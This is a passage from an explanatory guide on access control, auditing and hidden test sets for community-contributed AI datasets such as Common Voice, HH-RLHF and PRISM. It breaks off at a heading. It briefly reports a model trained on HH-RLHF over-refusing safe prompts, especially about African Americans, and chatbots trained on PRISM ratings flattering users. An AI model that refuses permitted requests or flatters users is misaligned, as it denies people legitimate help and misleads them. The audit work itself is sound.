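Stewards can choose from five gates, listed here from the loosest to the strictest. A strict scheme usually includes the looser gates as well.

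| Gate | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms: the user ticks a box | Simple scraping software; honest people who didn't know the rules | Anyone who ticks the box under a false name |
| Verified identity: the user proves who she is | Anonymous harassers | A named person with a bad purpose |
| Individual approval: the steward reads about the project first | Forbidden uses; requests for fields the project doesn't need | Applicants who lie or later change their plans |
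| Signed data use agreement: the user's institution also accepts liability | Casual sharing with colleagues and partners | Leaks; users whom the steward can't afford to sue |
| Secure environment: the data stays on the steward's computer | Copying of the whole file | Whatever a user remembers, photographs or takes out inside a trained model |

Click-through terms do little to protect the people most at risk. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the English part of Mozilla's speech collection, includes 11 speakers who gave their gender as transgender and 17 who gave it as non-binary. Users can download it after creating an account and accepting the terms. Mozilla can ban users who misbehave, but a ban doesn't help the 11 transgender speakers if someone registers in order to find them.

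Stewards at universities easily miss that identity checks can exclude activists and freelance auditors. The quickest check is a work email address, which they may not have. A video call or a reference from a community organisation takes longer but lets them verify their identity.

Getting a signed agreement can also be slow because a researcher usually can't sign for her university, so the document goes to a legal office, where it may sit for weeks. The steward can shorten the wait by offering one standard, non-negotiable text. A tiny start-up can sign the same day, but its signature offers less protection because it has little to lose in a lawsuit.

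Price also restricts access, but it selects people by budget rather than by the risk they pose. The Linguistic Data Consortium, an American supplier of speech data, reminded companies in its *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026) that they must be members to get a commercial licence for almost any of its collections. Non-members may not even use the data to test a product they intend to sell. A steward who copied that rule would keep out small African firms and admit any large company.

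Different parts of a dataset can have different access rules. For example, ratings about religion might need approval and a signature, while voice recordings stay in a secure environment. A scheme can also admit some groups before others, as Howard University did when it began its staged release with historically Black institutions.

### Secure environments

In a secure environment, an approved user logs in to the steward's computer and works there. She can read the rows and run code on them, but she can't download files, paste text into another program or reach the internet. Staff check any table or chart before she takes it out. They look especially for small groups, because a table with only one Chichewa-speaking nurse identifies that nurse almost as well as her name would.

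AI research fits this arrangement less well than most social science does. A sociologist mainly wants to take out averages, but someone training a reward model wants to take out the model itself, which contains millions of numbers that nobody can check by eye. The steward can test the model for leakage, keep it inside, or release only its scores. Training also needs graphics processors, which cost much more than an office computer. However, blocking the internet prevents researchers from making the common mistake of asking a commercial chatbot to label or summarise text, which they may not think of as sharing the contributors' stories with a company.

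A small steward may prefer a simpler version with no remote login. Users write their code on a made-up sample with the same columns, and the steward runs it on the real data and returns the results. OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing health records, works roughly like this and publishes a log of what researchers run. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, also tests them on recordings that developers don't receive. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) describes 11 private test sets from two data companies, covering five accents. Developers can learn that a recogniser does badly on an accent, but they can't listen to the failures to find out why.

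### Handling a request

Suppose a doctoral student in Accra requests 2,000 restricted ratings of answers about religion, with each rater's age and denomination. She wants to test whether a reward model gives lower scores to answers that express Pentecostal views. A two-page form should be enough for her to state who she is, which fields she needs and why, what she will publish, where she will keep the data, who else will see it and who pays for the work. A coordinator checks the form for gaps within two working days, so that she doesn't wait a month to learn that it was incomplete.

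Three reviewers then read the form. One comes from the contributors' community, one knows the research methods and one understands data security. They need only four criteria, which the steward publishes in advance:

- Contributors have accepted this kind of use.
- The project needs every field it asks for.
- The applicant can keep the data safe.
- No reviewer can describe a serious harm that the agreement and safeguards would fail to prevent.

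The student would probably get the ratings and denominations, but with age bands instead of exact ages. The criteria don't include her university's fame, the result she expects or the brilliance of her design. A mediocre study rarely hurts contributors. As an exception, a steward may fairly reserve a hidden test set for careful work.

Two votes out of three can decide most requests. But if the community reviewer identifies a specific danger to contributors, the applicant should have to remove that danger before she gets the data. A general dislike of the project shouldn't have the same effect.

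Fifteen working days is a reasonable deadline for reviewing a request, and the steward has to decide beforehand what happens if the reviewers miss it. The safer option is to send the late request to whoever hears appeals and mark it as late in the public log. Approving it automatically could release dangerous data just because a review was delayed, and reviewers could turn people away by doing nothing if late requests were refused automatically.

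A refusal letter should name the criterion the applicant failed and explain what would change the decision. "Not suitable at this time" gives the applicant nothing to fix or appeal against. Appeals should go to one person who took no part in the decision and whom the steward can't dismiss over a ruling.

The public log records every request, including its dates, purpose and outcome, the reason for the outcome, and the applicant's country and type of institution. It names approved users so that contributors can find out who has their data. Refused applicants stay anonymous unless they want to be named, since some will have been refused only because they filled in the form badly.

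### What reviewing costs, and who does it

If 60 requests arrive in a year and three reviewers each spend three hours on every one, the work comes to

60 × 3 × 3 = 540 hours.

A year of reviews costs $7,290 at $13.50 an hour, the rate Tattle paid its Hindi prompt writers. A small dataset like Tattle's can therefore cost more to guard for one year than its contributors earned for writing it. The full cost would be higher, because this figure leaves out the coordinator's salary, the lawyer, appeals and any secure computer. Few security specialists in Europe or North America work for $13.50 an hour, and at $60 an hour the same reviews would cost $32,400.

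Most of the savings come from fully reviewing fewer requests. The steward could approve a request automatically if the user has proved her identity and signed the standard agreement, the purpose is on the permitted list, and the request covers only mildly sensitive fields. If half of the 60 requests qualify and the coordinator spends 15 minutes checking each, those 30 take 7.5 hours. The other 30 take 270 hours, so the total falls to 277.5 hours, or about $3,746.

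Applicants will soon learn which boxes lead to automatic approval. The steward should therefore send one in ten of the requests that qualify for it, chosen at random, for a full review. Three extra reviews add 27 hours, which brings the cost to about $4,111. If the reviewers find a false answer, the steward should narrow the automatic route.

The steward could charge companies for the review whether or not it approves their requests, so that it earns nothing extra by approving. Ten companies paying $411 each would cover nearly the whole bill.

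The community's seat on the panel takes three hours a request, or 180 hours a year, and a lone volunteer will probably quit by the summer. If six contributors share the seat, each works 30 hours and earns $405. With automatic approval and the random checks, the load drops to 16.5 hours each. They should receive the same hourly rate as the other reviewers, whichever way they vote, plus the cost of internet access and childcare.

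Contributors who serve as reviewers don't need to reread the abuse they wrote, because they can judge most requests from the request form and a list of the data fields. Contributors who don't want a seat on the review panel can still help revise the permitted uses at one paid meeting a year. The steward should publish the reviewers' roles but keep the community members' names private, because an angry applicant may live in the same town.

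### Common Voice moves behind a login

Mozilla's Common Voice is the largest collection of volunteer speech to become gated. Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has distributed it only through Mozilla Data Collective, where users must have an account and accept new terms.

Earlier that year, the Mozilla Common Voice team gave Mozilla's reasons in *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*. Communities had long asked for things its old site couldn't offer, such as licences other than CC0 and a place for recordings made elsewhere. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026), the rise of generative AI had also made some communities doubt open terms, though others still preferred full openness.

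In a discussion on Mozilla's forum, *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, one participant pointed out that public-domain terms make it hard to forbid using the data for synthetic voices. The participant wanted a data trust that would let each speaker allow speech recognition but refuse voice synthesis, and admitted that this would be cumbersome with tens of thousands of contributors.

The best argument for requiring a login is that it records who has the data, so they can be contacted if a contributor withdraws. This holds even if the data is free to all. In information supplied for Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)*, Mozilla listed two safeguards: keeping a list of downloaders so that it could honour the right to be forgotten, and reducing the number of copies on other sites. If a speaker withdraws, Mozilla can at least write to the people on its list, but it can't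 write to everyone who downloaded a copy from somewhere else.

### What communities can control on the new platform

Mozilla Data Collective gives data owners more choices than Common Voice used to offer. They can admit everyone or only certain types of user, write their own conditions, and ask for money or recognition. In May 2026 the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced an early test version of "Request to Access", under which the owner approves each person before they can download the data. Payments were to follow, with the owner keeping the whole licence fee and the user paying 5% on top.

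By then, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets, and the platform had become a separate British company. The Mozilla Foundation had committed up to $10 million to it and had already spent half. Uploaders pay nothing, so as that money runs out, the platform's 5% fee on licence sales would have to cover more of its costs. Raising $1 million a year from the fee would require $20 million in annual sales.

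Some communities want their data used only in their own region or only for research, and others accept any company except the technology giants, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). The platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, conceded to Axios that mechanisms to enforce such terms didn't yet exist, though the team was trying to build them. Approving each user is a partial answer because it can keep out a company the community distrusts, but nobody on the platform can see what an approved user does with the data after downloading it.

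Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), owners must enforce their own licences. Mozilla may monitor users but has no duty to do so. For example, a language group with four members would have to find its own lawyer to pursue a company in California that broke its licence.

The same terms are a particular problem for red-team data. They ban "toxic, hateful or harassing content" unless Mozilla approves an exception in writing, as well as health information and anything that could reasonably help someone identify people by their bodies or voices. An owner who wants an exception must explain the dataset, its legal basis, the permissions obtained and the safeguards. This is sensible, but it makes Mozilla a second steward that can refuse. Hosting is also exclusive unless the owner opts out at upload. These terms date from November 2025, before the platform became a British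 company, so a steward should check the current version.

### Objections to the move

Common Voice is still under CC0, but people no longer get the data in the same way. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, which carries a Mozilla Data Collective presentation, describes the collection as continuing "unchanged", which was true of the licence. On its page for the English release, Mozilla labels the data CC0 and also forbids users to host or share it anywhere else.

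The dataset's page bans hosting copies elsewhere, but its CC0 licence allows republishing, and it is hard to see how both can hold. Because Mozilla has waived its copyright, it must rely on the contract that users accept when they register, and that contract may not bind even those users as Mozilla intends. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit hosting a dataset elsewhere "except as expressly permitted" by the dataset's licence, and CC0 permits it. A court might decide that the specific ban on the dataset's page overrides this permission. A steward who wants to forbid copying should avoid this dispute by choosing a licence that forbids it.

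The contract also causes problems for users, who must cover Mozilla's losses if they break it. Some American state universities can't lawfully promise this, so a researcher at one would need to consult a lawyer before downloading recordings that are nominally in the public domain.

The move also left some people unsure whether the data was available at all. In *Multi-Axis Speech Similarity via Factor-Partitioned Embeddings*, O'Regan and Edlund (2026) wanted to test a method for finding recordings of the same sentence by different speakers. They called Common Voice the natural choice for a large test, but wrote that its English part had been unavailable since mid-2025, with no date for its return. Mozilla's new platform does list the English data. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* has 3,746 hours of English speech, and version 25.0, with 99,724 speakers, came out in March 2026, before the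 paper. O'Regan and Edlund instead matched recordings from one speaker against a collection of eight, and named the lack of diversity as a limitation. If they missed the new listing, the effect on their research was much the same as if they had been refused access.

### What became of the older versions

In its 2025 announcement, Mozilla promised that historical datasets would stay on the Common Voice website. In the October notice, Mozilla made Mozilla Data Collective the only source and asked researchers who need a particular version to get in touch, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice v24.0 Dataset Release Timeline* (2025) confirmed in December that all future releases would come from the new platform.

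The Hugging Face page for Mozilla Foundation's *common_voice_13_0*, an old version that people had built on, now has a notice about the move but no recordings. The page still showed 2,066 downloads in the previous month, probably because old scripts still request the data from it. Anyone who reruns a published experiment with such a script will get an error message.

A newer version of the dataset can't safely replace an older one. English 25.0 has only about 20 hours more speech than 23.0, and its test set has 16,403 clips against 16,402, but the clips themselves may differ. If two speech recognisers are tested on different versions, a difference of half a percentage point between them could come from the recordings rather than the software.

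Mozilla had already tried providing old data through email requests after an earlier redesign of the site. It then restored direct downloads because the process "wasn't working as well as we had hoped", as the team wrote in Mozilla Common Voice's *Need an old version of the dataset?*. It would be better to keep every version that published work has used behind the same login as the current one. The latest English release is 88 gigabytes, which costs roughly $2 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. If a speaker withdraws, Mozilla can remove her clips from the old versions and publish how many were removed.

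### Delays and refusals in other fields

Many papers promise data "on request", which leaves their authors to run an access scheme unpaid. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) describes requests for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that made this promise. Only 14% of authors replied, and about 7% sent the data. Psychologists did somewhat better in an earlier study, *The poor availability of psychological research data for reanalysis* (Wicherts and colleagues, 2006), which sought the data behind 141 articles. After six months, 73% of the authors had sent nothing.

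Data becomes harder to obtain as it ages. *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age* (Vines et al., 2014) studied 516 biology papers and found that the odds of the data still existing fell by 17% a year. At that rate, the odds after ten years are less than a sixth of what they were. People change jobs and lose laptops, so a steward needs an institutional mailbox that a second person can also open.

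A committee with staff can do much better. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (Ramos and colleagues, 2013) describes a committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that controlled access to data from six genetic studies. The committee approved 749 of 945 requests through 2011, or 79%. The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. Nine users were involved in eight breaches of the terms, mostly procedural, and none violated participants' confidentiality.

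Those figures are now fifteen years old and come from a rich government agency, so a steward shouldn't rely on them to promise an answer in eight days. They also measure only the time after the committee received the form. They leave out the two months an applicant might have spent getting her university's signature, and they don't include people who gave up before applying.

The same agency's rules have since become stricter. From January 2025, NIH required new users of controlled genetic data to meet a federal security standard with about a hundred requirements, which a small college may struggle to do. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, so even a careful scientist in Shanghai is refused before anyone reads her proposal. Community stewards may face similar legal limits and, if so, should state them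 on the first page of the form so that ineligible researchers don't waste time applying.

### Signs of a failing gate

Unanswered requests are the easiest failure to detect, provided the log includes them. The steward can also occasionally ask an outsider to apply for something harmless, using an ordinary name and the address of a little-known college. The reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

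A preference for famous institutions is harder to prove. Suppose the panel approves 18 of 20 requests from well-known universities and 12 of 20 from everyone else. With numbers this small, the gap could be partly chance, or the famous universities may have had better security. Reading the refusals will do more to settle the question than counting decisions for another year. If the panel refused a college in Kisumu for storing data on a laptop and let a professor at Stanford do the same, it is holding them to different standards. Reviewers can reduce the risk of favoritism by judging the purpose of a request and the data fields requested before they learn the applicant's institution.

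Stewards who refuse critics access to data can usually give a respectable reason. Patients objected that researchers on the PACE trial, a British study of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, had changed their definition of recovery. When one of these patients, Alem Matthees, asked for anonymised data in 2014, Queen Mary University of London refused, partly citing participants' privacy. A tribunal ordered the release in 2016. Under the original definition, 7% of patients had recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy, compared with the 22% the researchers had reported. The researchers defended their revised definition, and they may have been sincere about privacy too. But the university was deciding whether outsiders could check its own work, and Matthees had to spend two years getting an independent decision.

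Copies of the data on other sites may mean that the gate is too weak, or so slow that people have stopped using it. A steward who finds a copy should first check what it contains. If the copied fields are harmless, it makes sense to release them openly, because the gate now delays only the people who obey the rules. If they are dangerous, the steward should keep the gate and try to get the copy removed, since a file on an obscure forum still reaches fewer people than an official download.

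## Letting outsiders reproduce and audit the work

Outsiders need different access depending on what they want to check, so a steward who grants or refuses "audit access" as a single thing will give some of them too much and others nothing they can use. Alem Matthees needed individual participants' data from the PACE trial to recompute a published figure. Someone who wants to know how many Muslims contributed to a red-team dataset needs only a count. Someone who doubts that a company trained on the data it names needs access to the company's internal records.

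### What different outsiders need

| What the outsider wants to do | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Rerun a published result | The exact version of the data behind it, with the code and settings, in a secure environment if any fields are restricted |
| Test the claim on new data | None of the contributors' rows; the collection instructions, the definitions of harm and a way to query the model |
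| Check labels and coverage | Full rows that the outsider picks at random, the instructions to raters, and counts by group |
| Verify what a developer trained on | The developer's training files and logs, seen from inside the company |
| Investigate a complaint | The rows, model version and records that concern the complaint |

Rerunning a study's code on its original data can show that the researchers reported their calculation correctly, but their claim may still be false if the data was labeled wrongly. Collecting new data is a better test and can be done without involving the original contributors again, but it is expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) puts crowdworkers' pay for Anthropic's red-team data at $60,000 or more and the full cost at least ten times higher, so few university groups could repeat the exercise.

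A steward can at least make it easier for outsiders to try to reproduce a dataset. Baack and colleagues call a dataset replicable if its makers disclose enough about their sources and processing for an outsider to build something similar. For community data, that means publishing how participants were recruited, what instructions they received, how harm was defined and what participants were paid. These documents rarely expose anyone, but a recruitment notice that names a single church would expose its members.

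Checking what a developer trained on is much harder. An attack on the finished model may suggest that it learned from a particular record, but somebody has to read the training files to show that the developer used nothing else.

Investigating a complaint usually requires little data. Suppose a Dalit user reports that a platform's filter missed a caste slur that Tattle's list marks as severe. The investigator needs that entry, the version of the filter and the platform's record of the post, but not the other 650 or so slurs on the list.

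### The case for open data

When data is open, people the steward didn't choose can check it. Even a fair review panel can't replace them, because a panel asks applicants what they want to find out, and people often make useful discoveries by opening a file out of curiosity. A form, a signature and a wait of several weeks are enough to stop a student with only a hunch.

Outsiders found problems in Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" preference data without being invited to audit it. For the harmless part, crowdworkers provoked a model, saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which made the other the "harmless" choice. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* examined 4,200 of these "harmless" choices. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance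 by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but crowdworkers had judged the other answer to be worse.

Training on such choices can make a model look safer than it is. The auditors trained three small, older models on the data. One, GPT-2 large, went from refusing almost no unsafe prompts to refusing 61%, but it also refused 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. A developer that published only the 61% would have reported a success and left out that the model refused most safe prompts about a group it was supposed to protect.

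The audit has its own weaknesses. Its authors labelled the conversations themselves, with one label per conversation, and detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The percentages don't describe current chatbots, because the authors chose old models so that any safety behaviour would come from this data. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports another fault in the data: the preferred answer was wrong in more than 40% of 50 items from the same source. Those items came from a filtered subset, so the error rate for the whole file could be quite different.

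Opening a dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it soon. Anthropic released the data in 2022, but the audit didn't appear until late 2024, after people had trained more than 200 models on the data. In August 2026, AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, a page on the Indian government's dataset site, still described the data as a record of "nuanced human judgments about response quality and safety".

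The argument for openness is also weaker when release could hurt contributors, because much of this work needs only a sample. With 400 random rows instead of 4,200, the auditors could have measured the harmful share to within about 5 percentage points instead of 1.5. A steward of restricted data can let a competent outsider draw 400 rows and read them in a secure environment. The outsider must draw the rows, because a steward could pick the 400 best.

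### What reuse of PRISM revealed

PRISM is a closer precedent for community data because it links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed demographics, and *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dataset has none. Kirk and colleagues disclosed PRISM's main gaps themselves: all participants spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. Other researchers then found problems in the ratings.

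Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant greeted a model with "Hello" three times, got the same friendly reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The typical rater was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs, so the overall figure can be as low as 20% only if a few raters supplied many of the consistent pairs.

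In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters saw more harm. Their consistency doesn't prove they were right, since someone who rates every prompt as harmful is also consistent. But anyone citing a community's ratings as its settled opinion should first check whether removing the most inconsistent raters changes the result.

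Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with what they rewarded. Ratings were at least as closely tied to length, formatting and refusals, which the survey never mentioned, as to text measures of the qualities it did ask about. Information about individual participants improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11. With about six conversations per person, a developer who wants full profiles to personalise a chatbot therefore has a much weaker case for access than an auditor. Chen and colleagues used open data but share their own code and analysis data only on request until their paper is through review.

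These analyses depend on the identifier that links each person's ratings. A steward should normally restrict that identifier when the topics are sensitive. The researchers could have done the same work in a secure environment if a panel had approved their access. Few lists of permitted purposes would include testing whether the ratings are meaningful, so the list should allow any check of the data's quality without requiring a hypothesis.

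### What Anthropic's red-team data can't show

Anthropic's red-team transcripts and preference data are in separate files in the same repository, "HH-RLHF". Even specialists can mix them up. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list "HH-RLHF" as about 38,000 comparisons, which seems to combine the preference data's format with the red-team file's size.

The red-team file contains 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues published enough about the crowdworkers for readers to see how narrow the group was. About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, and some of them worked from templates. Only 115 completed the demographic survey, and 94 of them were White, ten Black and one Hispanic.

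Nobody can tell from this file whether Black crowdworkers found different faults, because the survey was anonymous and its responses aren't linked to the attacks. A project that wants to know whom its testing missed should usually record group membership and restrict access to it. But if a label could lead to violence or prosecution, it is safer not to collect it.

Ganguli and colleagues also published their reasons for and against release, and other stewards should do the same. The data could help others build safety filters, and few could afford to collect it themselves. But people could use it to train harmful models, some readers would find it upsetting, and the software that removed personal details might have missed some. Anthropic also worried that people would pick out nasty examples and cause it "negative press". It was honest to say so, but a panel should ignore this concern because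 embarrassing the developer doesn't harm contributors. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers that it might publish their transcripts without names, and it did.

### Frozen versions, tables and samples

An outsider who reruns a result has to know that their file is the one used in the paper. The steward can make this possible with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the paper includes the hash, a reader who gets access five years later can recompute it and compare. The steward also has to keep the old version of the file, which Mozilla struggled to do with Common Voice.

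Withdrawals complicate verification, because deleting one row changes the hash of the whole file. Baack and colleagues note this conflict between letting people opt out at any time and keeping a dataset that others can verify as identical. A steward can instead add a secret random number to each row, hash each row separately and publish the list of hashes. Without the random number, an attacker could guess what a short row contains and test the guess against the list. When a contributor leaves, the steward deletes her rows and their random numbers, and an auditor can still confirm that the other rows are unchanged.

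When contributors withdraw their data, the result usually changes little. If a chatbot failed on 300 of 2,000 prompts, its failure rate was 15%. Removing any 20 of those 2,000 prompts would leave the rate between 14.1% and 15.2%.

Summary tables can reveal gaps in coverage without exposing individual rows, as long as the groups are large. An audit of Anthropic's preference data counted how often 50 identity terms appeared. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the part where crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. Anthropic could have published those counts without releasing any prompts. But someone has to think of making the table, and a steward with something to hide can leave it out.

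A small public sample shows outsiders the data's format and lets them prepare their code, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. If 1% of the labels are dangerously wrong, a random sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### Sending the test to the data

If the steward runs outsiders' code on the real data, the outsiders can reproduce a number without seeing the rows behind it. But they can't notice anything they weren't looking for. For example, an auditor who receives only a count of harmless answers can't discover that many of them just repeat the question.

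Federated evaluation applies the same method across several stewards. Suppose groups in Kampala, Hyderabad and Seoul each hold red-team prompts that they won't share. An auditor sends all three the same model and scoring program, and each group returns the number of prompts tried and the number of failures. If the results are 30 of 300, 90 of 600 and 20 of 100, the model failed on 140 of 1,000 prompts, or 14%. The auditor should also publish the separate rates of 10%, 15% and 20%, because readers can't see from the average which group fares worst. Even then, she can't tell whether Seoul's rate is highest because the model serves that group worse or because its prompts were harder.

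Closed chatbots are a problem for both methods because a developer usually won't send its model to Kampala. The steward has to send the prompts to the developer instead, and the developer could keep them and train on them. The steward needs either a written promise that the developer will do neither, or a neutral computer that both sides trust to run the prompts on.

### Synthetic copies and FlexOlmo

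A steward can also have a language model invent rows that resemble the real ones, but auditors can't find errors in the real data by checking invented rows.

Synthetic copies may also lose the differences between people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original project to compare four chatbots. The participants agreed to have their new answers linked to their old ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's PRISM profile. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they matched a person's individual judgements far less well than that person's own repeated answers did. They also raised different topics from the real participants and were much more similar to one another. A synthetic copy is therefore most likely to lose the unusual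 contributors whom a project worked hardest to include.

The real participants also revealed that chatbots trained on PRISM ratings flattered users more and tried harder to form relationships with them, which a copy could have missed. People rewarded this behavior in a short test, though it could harm them in the long run.

FlexOlmo, a method the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, lets data owners help train a model without handing over their data. Each owner starts from the same public model and trains an extra module on its own computers, keeping the public part fixed so that the modules will fit together later. The owner shares only the module. The developer then joins the modules into one model, which selects the modules to use for each piece of text. Anyone who runs that model can leave a module out.

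Auditors can run the model with and without a community's module to see what the data contributed, but they still can't check individual labels. A module may leak some of its training text, and if only one person withdraws, removing the module removes the whole group's contribution. The institute tested the method on large text collections, and two thousand red-team prompts would probably be too few to train a useful module. A large dialect archive with its own computing power is a more plausible user.

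### Hidden prompts and how many a test needs

A hidden test set stops developers from training on the test. MLCommons, the consortium Tattle wrote its Hindi prompts for, uses one in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. The first full version, released in December 2024, had 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half hidden. MLCommons runs the hidden prompts itself and publishes a grade. Outsiders can't check those prompts for errors and have to trust an organisation whose members include companies that it grades.

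A steward who splits a dataset in this way must make sure that each part is large enough to be useful. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of prompts about one group and 15% of prompts about another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. For each group she needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680 prompts.

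The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

A set of 2,000 prompts, with 1,000 about each group, could be split as follows:

| Hidden prompts | Chance that the hidden part detects the gap | Public prompts | Chance that the public part detects it |
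|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 0 | – |
| 1,600 | 86% | 400 | 33% |
| 1,360 | 80% | 640 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 1,000 | 67% |

Splitting the 2,000 prompts evenly leaves neither part with enough. If the steward plans to publish scores from the hidden part, it should keep about 1,360 prompts there. The other 640 are enough for outsiders to read, criticise and use to find larger gaps. If the prompts cover four groups equally, each group has only 500, and even hiding all of them gives only a 67% chance of detecting the gap between any two groups. The steward then has to collect more prompts or stop claiming that the test can compare the groups.

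The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but forty versions of one template are not much better than one prompt asked forty times. If each template produces ten prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many prompts, or about 1,300 per group. Tattle's template prompts have this weakness, and so does Anthropic's much larger file, because 50 prolific authors each wrote many of its prompts. All versions of a template should also go into the same part, either public or hidden. Otherwise a developer can train on the public versions and do well on the hidden ones.

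An audit needs fewer prompts if they are matched, meaning that the auditor writes each prompt twice and changes only the name of the group. Suppose the chatbot fails on both versions in 8% of pairs, on only the first group's version in 2%, and on only the second's in 7%. The auditor then needs about 280 pairs, or 560 prompts, instead of 1,360 without matching.

Every test of a closed chatbot shows the hidden prompts to its developer, so the steward should replace some each year and publish the retired ones that are safe to release. Outsiders can then check the labels, though a year late.

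### Rules that can compel access

A conference may be the first to demand access to a research team's data. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepts ordinary papers without code or data if the authors give a good reason. Its datasets track is stricter, and its 2025 rules required that people be able to obtain a dataset without personally asking its authors. An access process run by an independent steward might satisfy that rule, but a promise to answer emails would not. A team should read the conference's rules before it promises contributors that their data will stay closed.

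The EU's Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers without commercial interests have been able to apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study serious risks to people in the EU. Platforms must also let researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. A researcher could apply for data on how often a platform's filter misses Hindi slurs in posts that people in the EU see. She couldn't use the Act to demand Tattle's slur list, and she could demand an AI company's data only if the Commission had designated the company's service as a very large platform or search engine.

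The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The official template mainly requires the names of large datasets, so a few thousand red-team prompts may never appear in the summary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act also gives national regulators access to training and test data for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, but the EU has postponed most duties for those systems until at least December 2027.

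All these powers under the AI Act belong to regulators, so an auditor or contributor who suspects a company of misusing a dataset has to persuade a regulator to act.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies now give a few outsiders much deeper access by agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that independent teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. The non-profit evaluator METR had more access in a February and March 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.

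METR also handled secrets sensibly. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and tried to mark each conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know where they are relying on METR's word.

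In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also admitted embedded evaluators, who work inside the company under limits on what they may publish. A similar arrangement could solve the hardest problem in the table of needs, because an evaluator with access to the training files could check whether a developer kept to its data use agreement. Much would depend on the terms, since a company with too much control could pick a lenient evaluator, redact almost anything by calling it confidential, or delay a finding until it is useless. For community data, redactions should cover only details that could identify a contributor or enable an attack, and delays should have a fixed limit. The evaluator should also be free to say whether a redaction affected her conclusions.

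An AI risk expert who doesn't speak Luganda can't judge whether a Luganda label is right, so contributors should nominate at least one evaluator. Singh and colleagues found that public red-teaming events restrict people to judging systems that companies have already built. The developer should therefore admit the nominee while it is still deciding how to use the ratings, so that the nominee can object before the training run.

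## Handling leaks, withdrawals and failed stewards

An evaluator inside a company may discover that its engineers used a dataset for something the agreement forbids. Most stewards have no such evaluator and may hear of a leak only when a stranger emails to say the file is on a forum. They then have just hours to act, so they should decide how to respond to a leak before they release any data.

### The first week after a leak

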